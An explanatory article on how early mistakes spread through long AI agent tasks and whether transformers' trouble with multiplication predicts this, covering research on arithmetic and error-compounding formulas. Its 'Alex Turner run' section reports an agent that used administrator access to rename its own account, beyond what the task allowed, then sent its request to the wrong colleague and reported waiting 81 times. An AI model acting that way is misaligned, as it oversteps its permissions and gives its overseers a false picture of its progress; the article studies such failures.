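# How early errors spread through long agent tasks, and whether arithmetic failures predict them

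## How can one early error spoil a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending a message, and using the result of each to help choose the next. A long task takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Later steps usually build on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can ruin everything after it, even if the later work is competent. This problem matters more as agents take on longer tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task coding agents can finish unsupervised doubles roughly twice a year.

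Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all language models, also have trouble learning arithmetic such as the multiplication of long numbers, in which a digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the input. At first glance, this weakness seems related to the spread of errors in long agent tasks, because both involve carrying information across a long sequence without corrupting it. This raises the question of whether trouble with multiplication helps predict how agents fail.

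### How a language model works through a task

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from earlier positions, weighted by how much each should count. The network then gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The number of layers is fixed, so the network goes through the same number of rounds of processing to predict the last word of a proverb as to predict the middle digit of a large product.

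Models can get round this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model can write 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30), then add them to get 408, instead of trying to produce the answer at once. Each token then needs only a small calculation, because the model can attend to the partial results it has already written. But an error in a partial result can carry through to the answer. If the model writes 46 instead of 48, it gets 406 even when it adds correctly.

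A model's context window limits how much text it can use at once. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, including both input and output. The model may not use a fact even when it is in the window. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall information less accurately as the window fills. The guide attributes this partly to attention, which has to relate pairs of tokens whose number grows with the square of the text's length, and partly to training data, which contains fewer long sequences than short ones.

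Anthropic defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Rahman and colleagues divide each pass through the loop into a thought, an action and an observation (whatever the environment returns). One pass is a step, and the full record of steps in one attempt is a trajectory.

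Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model receives its earlier statements as input, with nothing to show which are true and which are false. An error can therefore persist in the text the model rereads. It can also persist outside the prompt, in a file or account the agent may have altered.

### The Alex Turner run

One recorded run shows both. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company, which has internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat, and a language model playing the staff. One task tells the agent to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, clone the repository (copy it to its own machine) and start a server.

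The task is a dependency chain, in which each step needs the result of an earlier one. The server depends on the code, the code on the address, the address on a reply from Alex, and the reply on a message that reaches him.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, went through the released record of an attempt by Amazon's model Nova Pro. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The staff directory now listed two people of that name, one of them the agent. It then guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, all without success. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote: "Hi Alex,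 could you please provide me with the repository URL". The agent met every later prompt to continue with the statement that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did so 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had cloned nothing and had not restored the account's name. (Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as the renaming of another user; the released record shows that the account was the agent's own.)

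Nova Pro is a 2024 model, and even the best agent Xu and colleagues tested, which ran on the later Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 30% of the tasks. The run is useful for seeing how an error spreads through a task, but not for estimating how often current agents make errors.

After the message went out, the agent's context contained the false statement that Alex Turner had the question, and later steps treated it as true. Given that statement, much of what followed was sensible. Someone who has asked a colleague for a repository's address waits for the answer, because they can't clone the repository or start a server from its code without it. Even a second or third "still waiting" is reasonable. By the eightieth, though, a person would long since have sent a reminder or asked somebody else. The agent could also have checked whether the statement was true, since the directory showed the duplicate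 name and the conversation's header showed the wrong recipient.

The failed guesses were also bad moves, but they failed visibly, the agent tried something else, and no later step relied on them. The rename and the message, by contrast, both went through without an error.

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it is a decision that changes something rather than only reading the environment, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and takes the agent off every route that could still lead to a solution. The earliest such step is the first mistake. A root error is a new mistake, and a cascade error is one that follows from an earlier mistake. Recovery means that the agent solves the task despite a mistake, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake that they studied. In the Alex Turner run, recovery stayed easy for a long time. One look at the header and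 one new message would have put the agent back on course, though its account would still have had the wrong name.

The root error is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues place it at the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it, which was the first clearly wrong act and outside anything the task allowed. But the real Alex Turner was still in the directory afterwards, and nothing in the rename forced the agent to write to Mike Chen. One could fairly call the misdirected message a second root error, and the one that did the damage. Settling this would require rerunning the task without the rename. The long wait is easier to classify because it follows directly from the agent's belief that Alex had the message.

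### Three ways for a long task to fail

It helps to separate three kinds of failure in long tasks, which are often all attributed to the task's length. For example, suppose an agent has 200 invoices to process.

In the first version, the agent copies the amounts from 200 invoices into a spreadsheet. If it misreads invoice 12, the other 199 entries are unaffected. The agent is still more likely to hand in a flawed spreadsheet with 200 invoices than with 20, because it has more chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues call this repeated exposure. The errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more likely, and correcting it doesn't fix any others.

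If the agent keeps a running total, a wrong sum at invoice 12 makes every later total wrong, even if the agent does all 188 remaining additions correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of this kind and separates new mistakes from inherited ones with two measures. Step accuracy measures whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy measures whether the model has made no mistakes so far. After one mistake, the model can still have perfect step accuracy on the remaining steps, but its task accuracy can't recover. An early mistake may also lead to new ones, because the paper finds that models are more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, an effect it calls self-conditioning.

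The third version adds an instruction at the outset to leave out any invoice that the client has already paid. An instruction like this, which limits how the agent may do the task and applies throughout, is a constraint. By invoice 150, the record of the work may be too long for the context window. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. If the summary omits the instruction about paid invoices, the agent will start adding them in, even if it reads every invoice and does every sum correctly. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later.

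An agent can also fail to use information that is still available to it. In the Alex Turner run, the evidence against the false belief was on the screen, but the agent never used it. Wang and colleagues treat lost evidence and unused evidence as different faults. The distinction matters in practice because a longer memory would help only with lost evidence.

A run can fail in several of these ways at once. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) label failed runs separately for mistakes that accumulate from earlier steps, memory limits and forgotten constraints, and one run can have more than one label. To help tell the cases apart, we can imagine repairing the earliest mistake and letting the agent continue from there. If the rest of the run comes out right, the later errors came from that mistake. If other mistakes appear at about the usual rate, the task offered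 many chances to make one. If there is no early mistake to repair, but restating the original instructions halfway through fixes the result, the agent had lost track of part of those instructions.

The length of a run is a poor guide to the length of the task. Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish the number of actions an ideal agent would need from the number a given agent takes. They count buying headphones under a price limit as an eight-action task, however many actions an agent takes. The Alex Turner run was 98 actions long because of the error, and 81 of those actions were waiting.

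### Planning and execution

An agent can also make errors either in planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, or in execution, which is carrying out those steps. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and choose by cost and travel time. To execute that plan, the agent goes through a long series of small steps, each time looking something up and combining it with what it has found so far. Even if the plan is sound, the agent can lose track partway through the flights.

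The Alex Turner run contains both a planning error and an execution error. The agent planned badly when it decided to rename the account, though it carried out the renaming correctly. It made an execution error when it rightly decided to ask Alex for the address but wrote to Mike Chen instead. The two kinds are often hard to separate in practice, because an agent revises its plan after each observation and an execution error can lead to a bad revision. An experimenter can still test execution separately by giving the model a complete plan and checking whether it follows the plan.

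### What multiplication has in common with this

Multiplication is close to pure execution, since the method is the same every time. It also has many long-range dependencies, where the right output at one position depends on information far back in the sequence. The earlier example, 12 × 34, shows this when worked in columns. The units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 plus 2 × 3, which makes 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4. That last digit depends on all four input digits, two of them only through the carry. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that, to get a digit of the product right, a model needs the digit products from that column and every column to its right. Small transformers that they trained in the standard way, without written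 intermediate steps, got fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right.

A carry in a multiplication and a belief in an agent run play similar roles. Each summarizes earlier work, and later steps rely on that summary, so if it is wrong, the result can still be wrong even when every later operation is correct. But a model that answers a multiplication immediately has to compute the carry within a fixed number of layers, and it gets no feedback during the attempt. An agent keeps its intermediate results in text and files and gets feedback after every action, such as an error message or the wrong name at the top of a chat.

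The claim that failure at multiplication predicts failure in long agent tasks has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, the same defect in transformers causes both. In the weak version, the causes may differ, but a model's record on multiplication or similar calculations still helps to forecast how often its agent runs go wrong and how far the errors spread. Even the weak version would be useful, because a multiplication takes seconds to test and its answer is never in dispute, whereas Rahman and colleagues needed two annotators, and a third when they disagreed, to find the first mistake in each of their agent runs.

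## Why do transformers have trouble learning multiplication?

A person doing long multiplication on paper needs only the times table and addition, because they write down each carry before moving to the next column. A transformer that answers without written steps has to compute the carries inside its layers, from digits scattered across the input. For products larger than 12 × 34, it has to combine more digits and carries.

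### The digits of 1234 × 5678

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero. Then 1234 has a₀ = 4, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 1, and 5678 has b₀ = 8, b₁ = 7, b₂ = 6 and b₃ = 5. For each column k, Bai and colleagues give formulas that amount to the following:

- Column sum: sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k
- Running sum: tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right (zero for the first column)
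- Output digit: cₖ = the last digit of tₖ
- Carry: rₖ = tₖ ÷ 10, rounded down

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
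| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output digits give 7,006,652.

If the last digit of 1234 changes to 5, the product becomes 7,012,330, and its five lowest digits go from 06652 to 12330. The changed digit contributes directly only to the four columns from the units to the thousands. It affects the ten-thousands column through the carry, which rises from 6 to 7 and raises the running sum there from 40 to 41. Both sums send a carry of 4 to the next column, so no higher digit changes. Had the running sum been 39, the extra 1 would have raised the next carry too, and the hundred-thousands digit would have changed. The reach of an input digit therefore varies from problem to problem, so a network can't learn a fixed distance beyond which it can safely ignore a digit.

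The thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen digit products, and the millions digit can depend on all sixteen. Most language models also write the leftmost digit first, so they have to write the 7 before any of the columns that carry into it. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) describes earlier attempts to avoid this problem by changing the order or format of the digits.

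### One network, two ways of training it

Bai and colleagues reversed the digits of every number, so that the units came first, and ordinary training still failed. They looked for the simplest case in which ordinary training fails and another method succeeds, and settled on multiplying two four-digit numbers with a tiny transformer. It has two layers, each with four attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run side by side.

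Ordinary training gives the network the two factors and their product, with no intermediate steps. (The paper calls this standard fine-tuning, although the network starts from random weights.) After training on 80,800 problems, the network got about 81% of individual digits right, and 60 passes through the data didn't improve on that. Each answer has eight digits, counting a possible leading zero, so the network got about one and a half digits wrong per product, and about 99% of its products were wrong. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

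The method that worked is called implicit chain of thought. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* to avoid generating written steps, which take seventy tokens for a five-digit multiplication. They trained one network to imitate the internal activity of another that worked with the steps written out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first let the network write all the steps, then deleted some from the training examples at each stage until none were left.

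Bai and colleagues used this second version. For 1234 × 5678, the working would begin with 1234 × 8 = 9,872, then give 1234 × 70 = 86,380 and the running total, 96,252, and continue in this way up to 7,006,652. With each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the left end of the working. By the end, the network was training on only the two factors and their product, as the ordinary network had from the start. It got all 1,000 test products right.

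### Inside the network that succeeded

Since the two networks have the same architecture, the difference must lie in their weights. Bai and colleagues first checked which input digits affected each network's output. A network computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate digit before it outputs one. The researchers swapped one input digit for a random one and measured how much the scores for each output digit changed, using 1,000 examples for each pair of input and output digits. In the successful network, the scores for each output digit responded to the input digits it depends on, but in the ordinary network, the scores for the middle output digits did not respond to some of these input digits.

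They also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Here the quantity was the running sum, which in the worked example is 66 at the hundreds digit and 40 at the ten-thousands digit. The probe recovered the sum far more accurately from the successful network. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. The logit test strengthens the evidence by measuring an effect on the output.

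The successful network uses attention to store and retrieve digit products. In the first layer, a head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the position it is processing. In the second layer, when the network is about to produce an output digit, heads attend to the positions that hold the products needed for that digit.

The hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678 depends on 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6, plus a carry. In the pattern Bai and colleagues report, the first layer stores 2 × 8 at the position of the digit 8, and both 3 × 7 and 4 × 6 at the position of the digit 6. It stores 3 × 8 and 4 × 7, which supply most of the carry, at the position of the first output digit. The second layer then collects these products. (The researchers couldn't determine where the network gets 4 × 8, which matters less for this digit.) In effect, the network stores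 intermediate results at positions in the text without writing them out.

### Why ordinary training gets stuck

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error on the examples. Bai and colleagues tracked the loss separately for each output digit. The ordinary network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later learned the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. Their losses leveled off, even though these digits were by then the only remaining source of error and so the only thing driving changes in the weights.

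Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a state that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. One plausible reason is that partial knowledge is nearly useless for the middle digits. A network that has computed three of the four products in the thousands column still can't predict the thousands digit, because the missing product could change it to almost any other digit. Partial knowledge is more useful for the leading digit, since the first digits of the two factors give a fair estimate of it.

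If the network fails because it never learns to compute the running sum, training it to predict that sum should help. The researchers attached a simple readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running sum at every digit, adding its squared error to the usual loss. For 1234 × 5678, the targets would be 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0. The same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing or writing out intermediate steps at any stage. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it went on to learn the inner ones, with the hundred-thousands digit last. Its attention pattern resembled that of the network trained with disappearing steps, except that one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

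The original failure therefore shows that one training recipe didn't work, which doesn't prove that transformers can't multiply. A two-layer transformer could represent a perfect solution, but training on bare answers didn't find it. The recipe's results also vary with model size. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier result to show that scale doesn't solve the problem, but the two-billion-parameter model in that result reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, far above the 1% in the original failure.

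Both remedies require someone to know the useful intermediate results in advance. School textbooks supply these for multiplication, but few tasks people give agents come with a list of correct intermediate states.

### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Bai and colleagues attribute transformers' trouble learning multiplication to long-range dependencies. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, and that they disappear in a different layout.

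Wei uses binary numbers, whose digits (bits) are 0 or 1. He lays the two numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row's bit and its column's bit. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one cell down and one cell to the left, so all the products that belong to one output bit end up in the same cell of the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the cell below. Every step uses only information from a cell and its immediate neighbors. For 5 × 7, which is 101 × 111 in binary, the grid settles on 100011, or 35, after six steps.

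A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It computes each cell's new value from the three-by-three patch around it and repeats this until the grid stops changing. Wei tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, whose products have more than 2,400 decimal digits. It got every sampled pair right, but he tried only 50 pairs at the largest size, which took 4,106 steps.

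Wei gave the same grids to five other networks: three transformers that differ in how they encode position, a network called Mamba that reads its input in sequence, and a network that looks at one cell at a time. He reports that all five reached 100% accuracy when predicting a single step, but fell to zero when they ran step after step on numbers longer than those in training. He attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading a fixed total weight over the whole grid, so that a rule learned on a small grid changes on a large one.

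This result is relevant to long tasks because perfect scores on single steps didn't carry over to long runs. But the comparison changes both the number of repetitions and the size of the grid, and Wei attributes much of the failure to the size. One of the perfect single-step scores also looks odd, because a cell's next value depends on its neighbors and a network that sees only one cell at a time shouldn't be able to predict it perfectly.

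The larger objection is that the grid already contains every partial product in the correct place. To multiply from a row of digits, a network has to pair each digit of one factor with each digit of the other and keep track of which column each pair belongs to. The ordinary network in Bai and colleagues' study failed to learn this. Wei's encoding does it before his network starts, so the network only has to add and carry. His training also supplies the correct grid for every next step, much as the extra loss supplies the running sum.

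The carry may still have to cross thousands of cells in a 4,096-bit number, one per step. Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency, and compares it to sunlight, which takes eight minutes to reach the Earth without acting at a distance. That definition is reasonable, but part of his conclusion depends on it. He does show that the distance between digits that depend on each other is determined by the layout and the machine as much as by multiplication. But he doesn't show that a transformer reading an ordinary line of digits could avoid long-range dependencies.

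### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Another common explanation, that transformers have a fixed number of layers, describes a real limit but explains the failure at multiplication poorly.

Each layer of a transformer can do a huge number of operations in parallel. But when each operation needs the result of the one before, the network has to do them in successive layers, and a long enough chain will need more layers than any fixed number, unless it has a shortcut. For example, a hundred numbers can be totaled by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, instead of adding them one at a time.

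Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with majority-vote gates as well as simple ones, if their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially as the input grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Theorists believe that many problems that ordinary computers solve quickly lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so most claims that transformers "cannot" do something depend on that conjecture.

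Multiplication, however, lies inside TC⁰, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. A network can compute all the digit products at the same time, and there are shortcuts for adding them up. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can multiply n-digit numbers if its precision grows with the logarithm of n and its width with the square of n. If each internal number has only a small fixed number of bits, the required width grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Bai and colleagues' experiment is an example of training failing to do so.

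A transformer's fixed depth does matter for calculations with no known shortcut, such as tracking the order of a row of cups through a long series of swaps, or repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division each time. A single multiplication can be done in parallel, but a long chain in which each multiplication uses the previous result probably can't.

Writing out intermediate steps lifts the depth limit because each written result re-enters the network at the first layer, so the calculation can pass through all the layers again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) describes this as an increase in effective depth proportional to the number of steps.

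"Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought" studies nested expressions such as (7 × (2 + 3) − 4) × 6, with all numbers reduced modulo a prime to keep them small. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth that answers such expressions directly must grow in width faster than any polynomial as the expressions get longer. But a transformer with five layers and a constant width can solve them all if it writes out each simplified expression in turn. The experiments also covered linear equations and two classic programming problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written solutions learned to solve the problems and also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

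How much the steps help depends on how many there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes this for idealized transformers. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, which is enough to follow the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a related result, that T written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In its experiments, the steps also produced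 large gains on shuffles and repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

These theorems assume that the network executes every step correctly. Real models make errors, and tests in which they keep a running total measure how soon those errors appear.

### How well current models multiply

Merrill and Sabharwal cite *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, for the finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems with deeper computation graphs, which are diagrams of the operations that need each other's results. This fits the fixed-depth argument, but deeper graphs usually contain more operations too, so GPT-4 may have done worse because it had more chances to make a mistake. The finding is also dated, because Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4 as failing at four-digit by four-digit products, while several later models get nearly all of them right without writing any steps.

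*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,000 four-digit products, with ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The paper warns against treating these scores as a ranking, because the researchers couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Still, the highest scores rule out the general claim that transformers can't learn to multiply numbers of this size in one go. The scores don't show how the models learned to do it. Perhaps their training data contained enough worked multiplications to serve the same purpose as the disappearing steps, but this is a guess.

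Longer numbers are harder for models to multiply. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures difficulty by multiplying the number of digits in the two factors by the number of those digits that aren't zero. By this measure, 47 × 36 scores 16 and 1234 × 5678 scores 64. Accuracy in the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models tested fell sharply as the score rose, and was often close to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the digits correctly more than 99% of the time, even from images, so the errors arose in the calculation.

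Small models still have trouble with much shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from single digits up to three digits by four. They allowed only ten tokens for the answer, which left no room for intermediate steps. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%, and accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, but its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Such errors are easy to miss because an answer of about the right size looks plausible.

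The wrong digits also follow a pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity (even or odd) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by exactly one, which Bolton and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the carries. The parity pattern resembles how Bai and colleagues' successful network represented digits. Its final layer placed the ten digits at the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A network that encodes digits this way could get the exact digit wrong but its parity right. However, the parity pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it probably isn't a general feature of how transformers multiply.

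Models do much better on long numbers when they write out their steps. Kreitner and colleagues tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. Models that answered without reasoning did very poorly at multiplication, and on average none of them got more than 60% of the significant digits right before the first wrong one. Results improved only when models could write out a large amount of reasoning, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. The researchers couldn't see whether the commercial models secretly used a tool, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

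*LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test in which models attempt seven multiplications five times each and may write out their working. The problems range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and include 1,234 × 5,678. In an update from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. A year earlier no model had solved the nine-digit problem, but the marking program had rounded the correct product, so the comparison is unreliable. Thirty-five answers are also too few to detect occasional errors.

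A model with a coding tool doesn't need to multiply, because it can write a line of code and have an ordinary program return the exact product. None of these studies measured how often models get the right answer this way. Kreitner and colleagues point out that a tool guarantees the calculation, but the model must still choose the right calculation and set it up correctly. If it enters 1235 × 5678 instead of 1234 × 5678, the tool returns 7,012,330 without any error message.

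## How fast do small errors add up over a long task?

If an agent adds up 200 invoices and gets each addition right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 200 right is about 13%. At 99.9% per addition, the chance rises to 82%. The difference between these two accuracies would be hard to notice on a short task.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

Let p be the chance that one step is right, and suppose that it stays the same throughout the task and doesn't depend on how the other steps went. Two steps are both right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

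- Chance of no mistakes in n steps = pⁿ

To find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). Dividing by ln(p) gives the horizon length:

- Horizon length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 = −0.693 ÷ −0.01005). The table gives the number of steps for other values, rounded to whole steps.

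| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without an error is close to 0.693 divided by its per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128, a model has to raise its per-step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and to go from 128 to 256 it has to reach 99.7%. Each doubling takes about half the accuracy gain of the previous one. A test of single steps would therefore show shrinking gains while the length of task the model could finish kept doubling.

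A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task without an error. For a 99% chance, which a business might want for its payroll, the task can be only 10 steps long, as the right-hand column shows.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, used the same formula more pessimistically in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He applied it to autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, as ordinary chatbots do.

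LeCun assumed that each token a language model generates has some probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem "without a major redesign". The slide cites *Faith and Fate*, the paper on GPT-4's multiplication errors, as support, so LeCun was already linking trouble with arithmetic to trouble with long outputs.

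LeCun kept the argument in a later lecture, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), but added the words "assuming independence of errors". He had called independence "a very strong assumption" in an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, perhaps 80% of them. He said the rest are too varied for any training set to cover, and he expects the model to fail on them.

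The algebra is correct, so any objection must be to the assumptions. Brando Miranda (2026) identifies three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

The assumption that every step has the same success rate matters least. If steps differ in difficulty, we multiply their individual probabilities instead of raising one probability to a power, and the product still shrinks as steps are added, unless later steps become more and more reliable. The least reliable steps then have the largest effect. One step with a 50% chance of success halves the chance of finishing the task, however reliable the other steps are.

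Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can change the result a great deal. For example, an agent might understand its instructions in half of its runs and make no mistakes, but misread them in the other half and get 2% of steps wrong. Its average error rate is 1% per step. The formula would give it a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake, but its real chance is about 51%, because all the mistakes occur in the runs where it misreads its instructions.

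Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones, is a more damaging kind of dependence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes it with a simple formula. The chance of failure at each step is a base rate q plus a coefficient c times the sum of the failure chances at all earlier steps, which equals q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With a base rate of 1% and c = 0.02, the chance of failure at step 100 is about 7%. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't fit the formula to data, and the growth can't continue once the predicted probability approaches one. Sinha and colleagues did find that error rates rise during a run.

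This kind of dependence doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, though, because it begins only after the first mistake, so it makes no difference on tasks where any mistake is fatal. It matters when an agent could still recover, because an agent that has just made one mistake would be more likely to make another while fixing it.

### What recovery changes

Suppose an agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but catches and undoes nine in ten of them before they do any harm. Then only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake. The task length at which the agent has an even chance of avoiding any lasting mistake rises from 69 steps to about 693, the same gain as making one-tenth as many mistakes. Over 693 steps it would make about seven mistakes, so even if each repair took five extra steps, repairs would add only about 5% to the run.

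Success still declines exponentially in this example, but more slowly, because one mistake in ten remains fatal. Miranda suggests a different model, in which an agent that goes off track can return at any later step. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 10% chance of returning at each step when it is off, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the task. Without recovery, it would have a 13% chance of still being on track after 200 steps.

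Real tasks probably fall between these two cases. A coding agent can fix a bug at any point before release, even many steps after introducing it, but an agent that has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person can't take it back. If some mistakes are irreversible, the success rate will still fall towards zero as tasks get longer, but only the irreversible mistakes will determine how fast.

The number of tokens in a text is also a poor measure of the number of chances to fail. By Miranda's calculation, a model with a 1% chance of a fatal error per token would have an even chance of writing about 70 tokens, roughly a paragraph, without one. At 0.1%, it would manage about 700. Models of the kind that Kreitner and colleagues tested write as many as 30,000 tokens of reasoning on one hard calculation. To get such a calculation right half the time, a model could make a fatal error on no more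 than about one token in 43,000. Either models choose tokens with extraordinary accuracy, or most bad tokens aren't fatal. The second explanation is at least partly right, since many wordings can express a correct thought, and a model can correct a wrong intermediate result in the next line.

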